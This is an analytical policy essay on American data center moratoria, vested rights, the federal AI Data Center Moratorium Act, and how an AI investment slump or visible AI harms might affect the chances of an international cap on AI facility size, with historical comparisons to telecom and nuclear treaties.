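American towns, counties and states have been limiting data center construction since 2025. Their experience is the closest available test of two opposed claims about growth. One is that large sites provoke enough opposition to make limits possible. The other is that building gives owners legal rights that protect their sites from any later limit. The first claim looks largely right for planned sites, since opponents have stopped many projects at that stage. The second looks largely right for approved and running sites, which the limits opponents have won mostly leave alone.

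### Towns and counties

Most local limits are moratoria, which pause permits or construction while officials write permanent rules. At least 100 localities had approved one by July 2026, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026).

In Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents, more than 100 people spoke against a billion-dollar data center project at a planning meeting that ran past 2 a.m. The township adopted a six-month moratorium in November 2025, and the developer later withdrew. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes the case and cites a count by the news site Heatmap, which found that developers canceled more than 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition, about 40 percent of the projects that faced such opposition.

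Voters in Monterey Park, California, also banned data centers permanently in June 2026. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and chose the more restrictive outcome in 40. Giella (2026), in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*, reports that they approved 27 measures against data centers and rejected 13 in favor. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

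Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, and five other Ohio communities banned them at any size, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). A 25 MW limit is about a fortieth of the IT power at New Carlisle, and it would apply to many ordinary cloud data centers as well as AI campuses.

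These thresholds cast some doubt on the claim that people oppose data centers because of their size. Ohio hosts Meta's Prometheus, so giant sites may well have helped start the backlash there. But residents of Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, fought a data center on a plot of less than seven acres. Many opponents seem to want no data center nearby, whatever its size, and a facility cap of 1 GW would not address their objection.

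### The states

By July, 14 state legislatures had bills to restrict new data centers (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). Crimmins counted 26 states in September, but that count includes looser "guardrails" (2026, *Data center moratoriums are sweeping the nation*). Few of the state bills have advanced far. In June, Collins found that they were struggling to pass, while towns were succeeding in restricting data centers (2026, *As data center worries grow, here is every US state*).

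Maine nearly became the first state with a data center moratorium. Its legislature voted to stop permits until November 2027, but the governor, Janet Mills, vetoed the bill because it did not exempt one project with strong community support.

New York's legislature went further on June 4, when the Senate voted 44 to 16 and the Assembly 102 to 39 for a one-year halt on state environmental permits for data centers above 20 MW, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill. On July 14 she issued a narrower executive order, which pauses discretionary environmental permits for sites that can use 50 MW or more. The pause lasts until a state agency finishes a study of the industry's effects, which Hochul expects to take about a year, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause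 on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

Hochul's staff said that an order was quicker and that the bill raised questions that needed more negotiation (Axios, *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight*, 2026). On December 2, the bill was still on its way to her desk, and its supporters rallied to urge her to sign it (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, 2026).

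Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, backs local moratoria but says the state has no authority to impose its own. Instead, she announced a halt, until July 1, 2027, on unapproved requests to use state land for data centers (Oregon Governor's Office, *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*). She also asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium. Local officials in eastern Oregon, where Amazon has many data centers, doubted in September that her measures would slow expansion there (Sierra, 2026, *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon*).

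Evidence from elsewhere is more limited. Campaigners in Ohio proposed a statewide ban on data centers of 25 MW or more and needed 413,488 valid signatures by July 1 to put it on the November ballot. In October, a senator in Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, proposed a three-year moratorium. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, chose to set conditions rather than a ban. Developers who want the state's support must meet environmental and cost requirements and win the community's consent.

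New York, Maine and Oregon, the states that moved furthest to limit data center building, host none of the world's seven largest known AI sites. They were giving up future projects and had no giant campus to defend. This fits the claim about building and rights, but three states are too few to prove much, and their governors, all Democrats, may have had other reasons.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

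The strictest proposal is a federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders announced in March with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. She introduced an identical bill in the House in June. The act covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or racks supplied with at least 20 kilowatts each, even if the site doesn't run AI.

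Under the bill, construction and upgrading "may not commence or proceed", so work would stop even at half-finished campuses. Sites already running could keep operating, but the bill counts server racks as part of the facility, so the ban on upgrading would probably stop owners from replacing old chips with faster ones. Such replacements are the main loophole in a freeze measured in megawatts.

The pause has no end date. To lift it, Congress would have to pass laws that do all of the following, and that expressly end the moratorium:

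- require federal approval of AI products before release;
- prevent job displacement and share AI's gains with the public;
- ensure that new or upgraded AI data centers don't raise electricity bills or harm the climate and environment;
- let affected communities reject these sites;
- deny them subsidies and require union jobs.

The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. The same leverage over chip supply could keep countries committed to a facility cap, but the bill would use it for much broader ends. Read literally, the ban could cut off an ally that has strict AI safety rules but no equivalent labor standards.

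The bill has little chance of passing for now. One expert forecaster put it at "less than zero", according to Understanding AI. Brookings reports that many members of both parties fear losing ground to China, though Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, has since called for a national moratorium.

### What the limits leave alone

| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves alone | Status in early December 2026 |
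|---|---|---|---|
| New York order | State environmental permits for sites of 50 MW or more | Projects with complete applications before July 14 | In force |
| New York bill | State environmental permits for sites above 20 MW, for a year | Projects already under construction | On its way to the governor |
| Maine bill | Permits until November 2027 | Too little for the governor, who wanted one more project exempted | Vetoed |
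| Oregon land pause | New requests to use state land | Requests already approved | In force |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Large tax breaks without a local vote | The OpenAI-Oracle campus already under way | Approved in April |
| Trenton, Ohio | Construction of sites above 25 MW | Possibly a 250 MW site already under way | In court |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Construction and upgrades of AI data centers | Running sites as they are | Before Congress |

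None of these measures would shrink a running site, so the American record contains no test of a rollback. They differ in how late they can stop a project. According to PoliticsNY's *New York pauses permits for largest data centers* (2026), the New York order spares any project whose permit application officials had already declared complete, even if nobody had broken ground. The bill's exemption for construction, described in Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval*, applies later in a project's life and so protects fewer projects.

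The order could still stop a lot of construction. In July, large projects in New York, including data centers, were seeking more than 12 GW of grid connections, though many of these requests were probably speculative.

### Vested rights

A developer has vested rights when it holds a valid permit and has relied on it, usually by spending a substantial amount. If the government then changes the rules, the developer may still finish the project under the old ones. The doctrine exists because few developers would start a large building if a council could ban it halfway through.

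States differ on when a project is far enough along to proceed under old rules. In *Avco v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), California's supreme court ruled against a developer because it had no building permit, even though it had spent over $2 million on streets, grading and other work. Bethlehem's planning commission was much more lenient in November 2026, when it approved the seven-acre data center under the old zoning rules because the developers had applied before the city adopted new ones in October.

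*Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, the law firm WilmerHale's advice to developers, describes three lawsuits against county moratoria. Only the one in Chatham County, North Carolina, depends on vested rights. ECO TIP West says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW data center after the county confirmed in a zoning permit that the site could be used for one. It argues that the moratorium can't override the vested rights it gained as a result.

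The other two suits concern the limits of county power. Hill County was the first county in Texas to adopt a moratorium, and a developer sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally lack zoning authority. The commissioners rescinded the moratorium after two weeks, and the developer dropped the suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees. In Imperial County, California, a developer argues that an emergency moratorium requires a "current and immediate threat" to the public, and that local opposition doesn't amount to one. A properly drafted national law would not depend on county zoning authority or on proof of an emergency.

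Trenton, Ohio, may provide a clearer test of vested rights. The city changed its zoning to allow data centers in 2025 and issued a zoning certificate that December to Prologis, a real estate company, for a 250 MW site. In November 2026, about 80 percent of voters approved a 25 MW limit. Prologis sued nine days later, saying it had spent more than $42 million. Knobel (2026) reported in *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* that construction was continuing.

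Trenton says it will defend the suit, but some residents don't trust it to. They asked to join the case, arguing that the city and Prologis "actually share a common goal" (Nissley, 2026, *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer's challenge*). A treaty could have a similar problem, because the government responsible for enforcing a cap may have invited the campus.

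These claims come very early in a project. At the typical price of $14 billion per gigawatt, excluding computing hardware, a 250 MW site would cost about $3.5 billion. Prologis had spent about 1 percent of that, and ECO TIP West had spent about 0.1 percent of the equivalent cost for its own site. If the developers win, a site can gain legal protection years before its owner has invested much in it.

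Developers can also hurry to get this protection, as they could during treaty negotiations. WilmerHale advises them to preserve vested-rights arguments and says obtaining key permits and documenting their spending may be important.

Vested rights under state law would not by themselves block a national cap, because valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Owners could still seek compensation, but the bigger obstacle is probably political. Maine's veto shows that a popular project can win protection without having a legal right to it.

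### Whether a building freeze would make AI safer

People worried about AI risk disagree about moratoria. The case for them is mostly about political leverage. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office, argues that a pause would give democracy a chance to catch up with AI. A freeze that ends only when Congress passes AI laws would give companies a strong reason to let those laws pass. It could also unite groups that rarely cooperate, since local opponents would get a pause in construction and AI safety campaigners would gain bargaining power.

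Critics reply that a freeze on building would leave existing chips running. Companies could move chips from serving customers to training new models, and put more effort into better methods. Very roughly, the largest site's computing capacity and the efficiency of AI methods each triple every year, so what the largest site can do grows about tenfold a year. Under a freeze with no chip upgrades, it would still grow about threefold a year from better methods.

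That would be a considerable slowdown, but only if other countries did not build the missing sites. *Pausing isn't policy*, an Asterisk essay by Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, argues that they would, and that the United States would lose the leverage it gets from hosting them. Companies could also prepare land and power supplies during a freeze, then expand very quickly when it ended. The delay would be worth much more if researchers used it to make AI safer, but the bill funds no such work.

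Another worry is that moratoria tie AI safety to weak environmental arguments. Press reports cite water more often than any other reason for local opposition, according to Heatmap, and almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell Township mentioned it. Understanding AI says that data centers use little water compared with farms or factories. It takes the complaint about electricity more seriously, since data centers use a lot of power and other customers sometimes pay for part of the grid upgrades. If the public came to see limits on AI as a way to save water, evidence that data centers use little of it could discredit those limits.

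Asterisk also warns that a moratorium led by progressives could make AI safety a left-wing cause. A reader replied in the comments that coalitions form this way, because people who care about the environment or jobs may listen to arguments about AI risk from someone who takes their own concerns seriously. Later evidence slightly favors the reader's view. Opposition to data centers crosses party lines, and the Republican representative Nancy Mace has supported a moratorium in South Carolina. But these opponents don't necessarily accept the argument about AI risk. The labor journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of human survival was "alienating" to some on the labor left.

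A freeze in one country looks weak as a direct safety measure, though its indirect political effects could matter more. The direct safety case would be much stronger if China and the other main countries that host data centers joined, which is why several critics of moratoria favor a treaty.

### When a site can move elsewhere

A company that loses a local fight can usually build somewhere else. After a developer withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar one about 100 miles away in Stokes County. The people of Matthews still succeeded in keeping the data center out of their town, but such a move would be a failure for a treaty meant to slow AI development.

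The same thing happens between countries. Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because of concerns about land and energy. Meanwhile, Microsoft, Google and Amazon committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Asterisk. Of the seven largest known AI sites, only Nusajaya is outside the United States. It is in the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the water from Singapore. Johor also has cheaper land, so the pause probably explains only part of the building there.

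The Netherlands tried something closer to a facility cap. In February 2022, after a dispute over Meta's planned campus in Zeewolde, the government imposed a nine-month ban on new data centers of more than 10 hectares and 70 MW. It exempted two northern areas that already had very large sites. Meta dropped the Zeewolde plan, but it could still build in other countries.

A global cap would leave no country where a company could build an oversized site. It would therefore need support from people who object to giant AI sites wherever they are built, and few local opponents have shown that they object to sites elsewhere. Understanding AI notes that the factories that make servers and electrical gear for data centers face virtually no opposition. Olson's argument about small groups helps explain why opposition stays local. Neighbors of a planned campus have good reason to organize because they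 would bear a large share of its local burdens, but most of that reason disappears when the developer leaves.

Local opponents might dislike a facility cap. If a limit of 1 GW made Microsoft split its Wisconsin campus into three, people in two more places would have a data center nearby. Local bans could also work against a cap by pushing developers toward the few places that still welcome them, where they might build larger campuses. Developers may not run out of such places soon, and a state government that wants the investment could in principle override local bans. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that states are unlikely to override them because data centers are so unpopular.

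The backlash could still make a treaty easier to ratify. More large campuses give more senators a local industry to protect, but Ohio's election shows that they can also give senators a reason to oppose that industry. Sherrod Brown made data centers a central part of his campaign, called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", and won. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data center construction. Neither result shows support for an international agreement, but a senator from Ohio could now vote for a freeze on new giant campuses without obviously defying the state's voters.

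## What an investment downturn would do to the chances of a cap

A fall in AI investment might make a facility cap easier to agree. If AI companies earned less than they expected, investors could refuse to pay for larger sites, and the companies would stop building them. The price of computing and the value of existing sites would fall. Owners would have less to defend, less money for lobbying and less influence over politicians. A freeze at the size of the largest existing site would cost them very little, because nobody would be planning to exceed it.

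This argument is stronger for a freeze than for a rollback. By the earlier estimates, a 1 GW site might earn $24 billion in its first year, while its full annual cost is $8.5 billion, including about $0.6 billion for electricity. The table shows what happens as revenue falls, counting electricity as the only running cost.

| Annual revenue of a 1 GW site | Would anyone build another? | Would the owner keep it running? | Annual loss if a cap halved it |
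|---|---|---|---|
| $24 billion | Yes | Yes | $11.7 billion |
| $6 billion | No | Yes | $2.7 billion |
| $1 billion | No | Barely | $0.2 billion |

Revenue would have to fall by about two-thirds before building such a site stopped making sense, and by well over 90 percent before the owner switched it off. Between those points the site is stranded capacity, meaning it earns more than it costs to run but not enough to justify what the owner paid. Anywhere in that range, a freeze would cost the owner little, but a rollback could still cost billions of dollars a year.

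In a very deep slump, a rollback would cost little and achieve more. Owners would normally move their excess chips to another site, but nobody would build a new site for chips that earned almost nothing. Some companies might welcome the cut. When a glut of Texas oil made prices collapse in 1931, many large producers supported state limits on output, and in 1935 several oil states signed a compact to coordinate their rules. Owners of small AI sites might support shrinking the largest ones for similar reasons.

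The last step of this argument is the weakest. A freeze that nobody plans to exceed has no effect until demand recovers. Owners who expected a recovery would still want the right to expand. Politicians would see little point in negotiating a treaty unless they expected a recovery too.

### Investment in late 2026

No such slump had begun by early December 2026. Chittum reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter and Microsoft's Azure revenue grew by 48 percent. Microsoft cut its forecast for 2026 capital spending by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald reports that it did so because other companies were late delivering capacity, not because demand was weak.

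Paying for AI campuses is getting harder. The four largest spenders had $62 billion of free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Alphabet's shares had their worst day ever after its October results, falling almost 13 percent.

The largest technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than twice last year's total, according to Bank of England estimates in Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". For example, a chipmaker may invest in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. Trouble at one company can then spread quickly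 to others.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) assumes in its October outlook that the boom in AI demand will moderate, and an IMF official named a correction in AI shares as one of several risks (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*), but the IMF does not forecast a crash. It also credits AI investment with offsetting the energy shock from the war in the Middle East (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*).

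One of the sharpest market falls of the autumn had a political cause. On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent and Nvidia 9 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Investors feared that Democratic victories would slow data center construction. A market strategist quoted in Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026), a Reuters report, pointed especially to the governorships Democrats had won.

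In this case the expectation of limits caused investment values to fall. A government considering a cap would have to worry that announcing it could start a crash, and more so as more of the economy depends on AI spending. If a crash had already happened, this would be much less of an obstacle, because share prices would have less far to fall.

### Planning reforms before a crash

Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, makes the fullest published case for using a crash as an opening for reform in *After the AI Crash* (2026). The argument starts from the gap between spending and revenue. J.P. Morgan analysts expected $5 trillion of AI infrastructure investment over five years, which would take about $650 billion in annual revenue to justify. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $17 billion in 2025. The gap has since narrowed, and by March 2026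 each company had reported annualized revenue of about $19 billion.

He describes two possible crashes. In a sectoral bust, like the one that followed the dot-com boom, companies halt construction and the weakest fail. In an economy-wide crash, circular investments and hidden debts spread the losses to banks, insurers and pension funds, as happened with mortgages in 2008.

In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, Ramzanali says Congress should prepare its response now because he thinks it wasted the last crisis. It wrote the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 in a hurry, and the largest American banks are now bigger than they were before 2008. One idea did succeed, a consumer finance agency that Elizabeth Warren had proposed before the crisis. Supporters of a facility cap could likewise have a text ready, as MIRI already does for its own, much broader treaty.

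His program is entirely domestic and would not limit how large a site may be. Congress would ban circular investments if they helped cause the crash, force companies to disclose data center debts, regulate cloud companies like utilities, and separate the ownership of AI models from that of data centers. It could also let national laboratories buy bankrupt data centers cheaply and run them as a public cloud for researchers.

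A public cloud could make a cap easier or harder to agree. A government can shrink a site it owns without fighting a private owner in court. But it would be giving up its own capacity, and the researchers who relied on the site would object. If the military also used the site, negotiators might refuse to discuss it.

The sites for sale would probably be too small for most caps to affect anyway. Ramzanali expects the first failures among neoclouds (smaller, heavily indebted companies that rent out AI chips) and special purpose vehicles (legal entities set up to borrow money for a single project). Most of the largest campuses belong to much richer companies. But Oracle, which owns the chips at Stargate Abilene, had a credit rating just above junk in March, and a special purpose vehicle is paying for Meta's Hyperion.

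### Rescues

Governments might not let the largest campus owners fail. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, a struggling American chipmaker, so it is willing to support a company it considers strategic.

Ramzanali opposes bailouts of AI companies. He argues that the usual reason for rescuing a bank, to protect depositors' savings in a run, doesn't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. He is more worried about a "slow bailout" through tax breaks and overpriced government contracts. *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, also predicts that struggling American AI companies would turn to defense contracts. A campus used mainly for military work would be closer to a national asset than one that served chatbots, and harder to give up in a treaty.

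Ramzanali thinks that if governments rescue AI companies, the public should get something in return, such as shares. But a government that owned shares would lose money from a cap on the size of the companies' sites.

A rescue also gives a government a chance to demand limits. In 2009 the European Commission approved Dutch state aid to the bank ING on condition that it shrink its balance sheet by about 45 percent. An American administration could similarly make an AI company accept a size limit in exchange for loans, but only if the administration already wanted one.

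### What happened after the telecom crash

The telecom crash of 2001 is a useful comparison because, as with AI, companies had spent heavily on physical infrastructure. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko explains that they laid fiber-optic cable in the belief that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year, when it was only doubling. At those rates, a network built for two years of expected growth would have 25 times the capacity it needed. Several companies went bankrupt, and the survivors lost 90 percent or more of their peak value.

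Much of the fiber lay unused for years, and new owners bought it for a fraction of what it had cost. Global Crossing, which had listed assets of $22.4 billion, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. The following year, Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5 percent of the company, which valued the whole of it at about 2 percent of those assets. The Indian company VSNL paid Tyco $130 million for an undersea network that had cost more than $2 billion to build. The American company Level 3 bought several other networks and eventually Global Crossing.

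The crash ruined the first owners but left the capacity in place. This weakens the argument that a downturn would improve the chances of a cap, because a new owner's opposition would depend on what the site could earn in future, however little the owner had paid for it.

The crash did not lead to limits on building networks either. Global Crossing and Qwest had swapped network capacity with other companies and counted the swaps as revenue, and WorldCom had committed the largest accounting fraud in US history. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened accounting rules for public companies. But in 2003 the telecom regulator freed the big phone companies from most duties to share new home fiber lines with rivals, partly to encourage the big companies to build more.

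A financial crash can lead to an international agreement fairly quickly. The world's main economies agreed on stricter capital rules for banks, known as Basel III, about two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. But those rules dealt with the weakness the crash had exposed. An AI crash would expose bad debts and circular deals, so reformers would probably start with those, as Ramzanali does, and would have no particular reason to limit the size of a site.

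### Why chips are not like fiber

Fiber lasts for decades, so its new owners could wait for traffic to grow. AI chips usually lose their economic value within a few years and wear out from heavy use, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. If a chip's rental price fell by 30 percent a year, a chip left idle for three years would lose about two-thirds of its earning power. By Epoch AI's figures, computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of a campus's cost, so most of the investment would lose value this way.

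Stranded AI sites are better candidates for a rollback than unused fiber would have been. If a slump lasted three or four years, many owners would have old chips and little reason to replace them, so a treaty could shrink their sites at low cost.

The buildings, cooling equipment and grid connections would still be usable after a crash. The economist Shane Greenstein told Transformer that AI data centers are poorly suited to most other work, so buyers would probably want them for AI. Companies with enough money could buy computing capacity for "cents on the dollar" and perhaps speed up their research, though a crash might still slow AI development overall by scaring off other investors. A freeze signed during a slump would have to count a site's electrical capacity even if its racks were empty. Otherwise owners could claim to be far below the limit and fill the racks later.

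Cheap AI chips might not help newcomers compete with established companies the way cheap fiber did. Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology policy specialist at Princeton, argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that three-year-old chips sold at steep discounts wouldn't threaten the established companies, which can afford the latest hardware. A bust could therefore leave fewer and larger owners. That would simplify negotiations, but those owners would also be best able to resist a cap.

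### Whether concern about AI would fade

A downturn could weaken support for a cap as well as opposition to it. *Bubble Politics*, which Leicht wrote after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, argues that AI policy is "overexposed" to a crash. Experts on advanced AI gained credibility by correctly predicting faster progress than most people expected. Politicians would take a crash as evidence that these experts had been wrong, even if it showed only that some investors had paid too much. Proposals to prevent catastrophes would lose the most support, because the case for them usually depends on AI becoming very powerful.

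Leicht doesn't think a crash would stop AI progress, since companies have already committed most of the funding for the next few years of computing capacity. Concern about the danger could therefore fall much faster than the danger. He advises people whose predictions look bad after a crash to keep quiet for a while, because explaining that they never predicted share prices would only remind politicians of the predictions they did make.

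This is probably the most serious objection to hoping for a crash, but it has weakened since he wrote it. Much of the concern in late 2026 comes from things AI systems have actually done, which a fall in share prices would not disprove. The Bank of England, for example, warns in the same report about fragile AI financing and about recent incidents that show how hard AI agents are to control, and evidently sees no contradiction between the two.

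Leicht also expects a crash to strengthen anti-AI populism, which he thinks would push out more careful policies. That could help a facility cap, since many populists already want to stop data centers. But if developers stopped proposing campuses, local opponents would have little to fight, and a freeze would lose some of its most motivated supporters at a time when it would require little sacrifice.

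### The effect on rivalry with China

A slump that hit American companies hardest would narrow the gap with China. If the largest American site stayed at 1.1 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's Horinger campus grew as Epoch AI projects, the ratio between them would be about 8 to 1 in early 2028, instead of the projected 25 to 1.

According to a Chatham House article, a downturn would make international governance harder. American companies would retreat to expensive products and military work while cheaper Chinese AI spread through developing countries. Washington might respond with new export controls, and the two countries' approaches to AI would diverge further. One of the article's premises, that language models had reached a plateau, has since proved wrong. But a slump with a different cause, such as a shortage of credit, could have the same effects.

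The slump might affect China too, but probably less severely. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Chinese policy focuses on using AI in manufacturing, logistics and public services, so less of the country's investment depends on speculative valuations.

Attitudes might not harden as much as Chatham House expects, for two reasons. An American slump would leave Nvidia with unsold chips and a strong reason to lobby for exports to China, which could lead to looser controls. And a country whose lead is shrinking has some reason to lock in what remains, particularly with a rule that stops growth at every existing site. But Trump rejected slower AI development because he wanted to keep America's lead, and a president with that aim would be more likely to subsidize construction than to stop it.

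### Which downturns would help

A freeze would have its best chance in a slump confined to the AI industry that hit the United States and China at about the same time. Demand for computing would have to stay below expectations long enough for companies to give up their plans for bigger sites, but not fall so far that governments felt they had to rescue the companies. Governments would also have to stay worried about AI while investors lost interest in it. All of this could happen together, but it is unlikely.

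A rollback would need a deeper and longer slump, with computing prices close to running costs and most chips near the end of their lives. Owners might then accept smaller sites in return for modest compensation. States would have to act before demand recovered, so they would need a treaty almost ready when the slump began.

A credit squeeze during strong demand would do much less to help a cap. It would stop some construction, but existing sites would become scarcer and more profitable, so their owners would fight a rollback harder. Companies would still want to build larger sites as soon as they could borrow again.

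An economy-wide crash would probably help neither kind of cap, because governments desperate for investment would welcome almost anyone willing to build. The main exception would be a rescue that came with limits on facility size. A slump in the United States alone would not help much either if China kept building.

Falling share prices alone do little to the chances of a cap if construction continues. Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November, according to Dow Jones, then recovered part of it. None of the four largest spenders has announced plans to build less in 2027 as a result.

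## Whether demonstrated harms make a later cap more legitimate

The growth of AI campuses could make a facility cap easier to agree if the more capable models trained there caused accidents. Governments that dismiss a forecast of disaster might accept a cap once they had seen some of the damage. But by then companies would have built more facilities and would lose more from a cap.

In 1980, the British technology scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma. While a technology is new, society could change it easily but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

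Collingridge thought technologies were especially hard to correct if they had long lead times, large units, high capital costs and a need for special infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. AI campuses fit this description well, except that owners replace the chips every few years and could change their plans each time.

He preferred many small units to a few very large ones because mistakes with small units are cheaper to fix. A facility cap would push the AI industry toward smaller units, so on his reasoning it might be worth having before anyone knows exactly what the harm will be.

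The dilemma is worse for some technologies than for others. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, separates what society knows about a risk from how well it can control it. Reactor accidents were hard to predict, but regulators could control the risk because it came from a fairly small number of facilities with competent operators. Parson puts AI in a much harder group, technologies so loosely defined that rules about them easily cover too much or too little. A cap in megawatts would make controlling AI more like controlling nuclear power, because inspectors can measure a site's power supply without agreeing on what counts as dangerous AI. But it would not improve anyone's knowledge of the risk, and nobody has shown that one 1,200 MW site is more dangerous than two 600 MW sites.

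### Why a shown harm may win wider consent

For a treaty, a cap is legitimate if the states and companies it binds accept that it is justified, even if they would rather not have it. Forecasts of harm are a weak basis for that acceptance because people disagree so much about them.

Suppose one government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will get out of control without new limits, while another thinks the chance is 2 percent. Then an accident happens that was 20 times as likely if AI is that dangerous as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the first government should now put the chance at 95 percent and the second at 29 percent. They still disagree, but the second government now has a good reason to consider a treaty. An accident that was equally likely either way should not change either government's estimate.

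A demonstrated harm is also harder than a warning to dismiss as a rival's propaganda. In September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development. China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) reports that Chinese experts told the state newspaper Global Times that both sides wanted to contain China. Chinese officials and experts could not easily dismiss damage by an AI agent to Chinese hospitals or banks as propaganda. An accident that harmed only Americans would be much less persuasive in Beijing.

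Waiting for consent is not always more legitimate, though. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that lockdowns are more effective early in a pandemic, and so more justifiable then, even though governments know less. A cap might similarly be easier to justify while it could still prevent harm. Waiting may win more support for a cap but make it less effective.

### Treaties that followed visible harm

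The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The harm it addressed had been obvious since 1954, when the United States tested a bomb about 1,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to the death of one of the crew, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). A 2001 study tentatively concluded that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

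Test ban negotiations began in 1955 and took eight years. The United States and the Soviet Union suspended testing in November 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Americans had supported testing by two to one in a July 1961 Gallup poll, seven years after fallout contaminated the Lucky Dragon, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

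The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, keener on a nuclear test ban, but they still disagreed about inspections. The United States had once wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, while Khrushchev would go no higher than three. The negotiators solved the problem by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad, and then needed only 12 days to agree.

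The political scientists Robert Williams and Paul Viotti, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, call the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty "a direct response" to concern about environmental damage. That concern explains what the treaty banned better than why the ban came in 1963. The treaty did much more to reduce fallout than to slow the arms race. The American military chiefs supported it only on conditions that protected further testing, and underground tests continued for three more decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. A facility cap could have a similar result if companies stopped building giant campuses but trained equally powerful models across several smaller ones.

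Governments reacted much faster to the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986. It soon killed about 35 people, and Parson cites an estimate that about 4,000 more will die early from cancer. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions. One requires a state to warn others quickly about an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other helps states get emergency assistance.

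Governments agreed quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects, and partly because the conventions required so little of them. Neither convention limited the size, design or number of reactors, and the last reactor at Chernobyl ran until 2000.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did limit an industry. In 1974, two chemists had warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The warning was enough for the United States to ban most CFC spray cans in 1978. It also led to an international convention in March 1985, but the convention set no binding cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments agreed in the Protocol to halve the use of CFCs by the end of the century.

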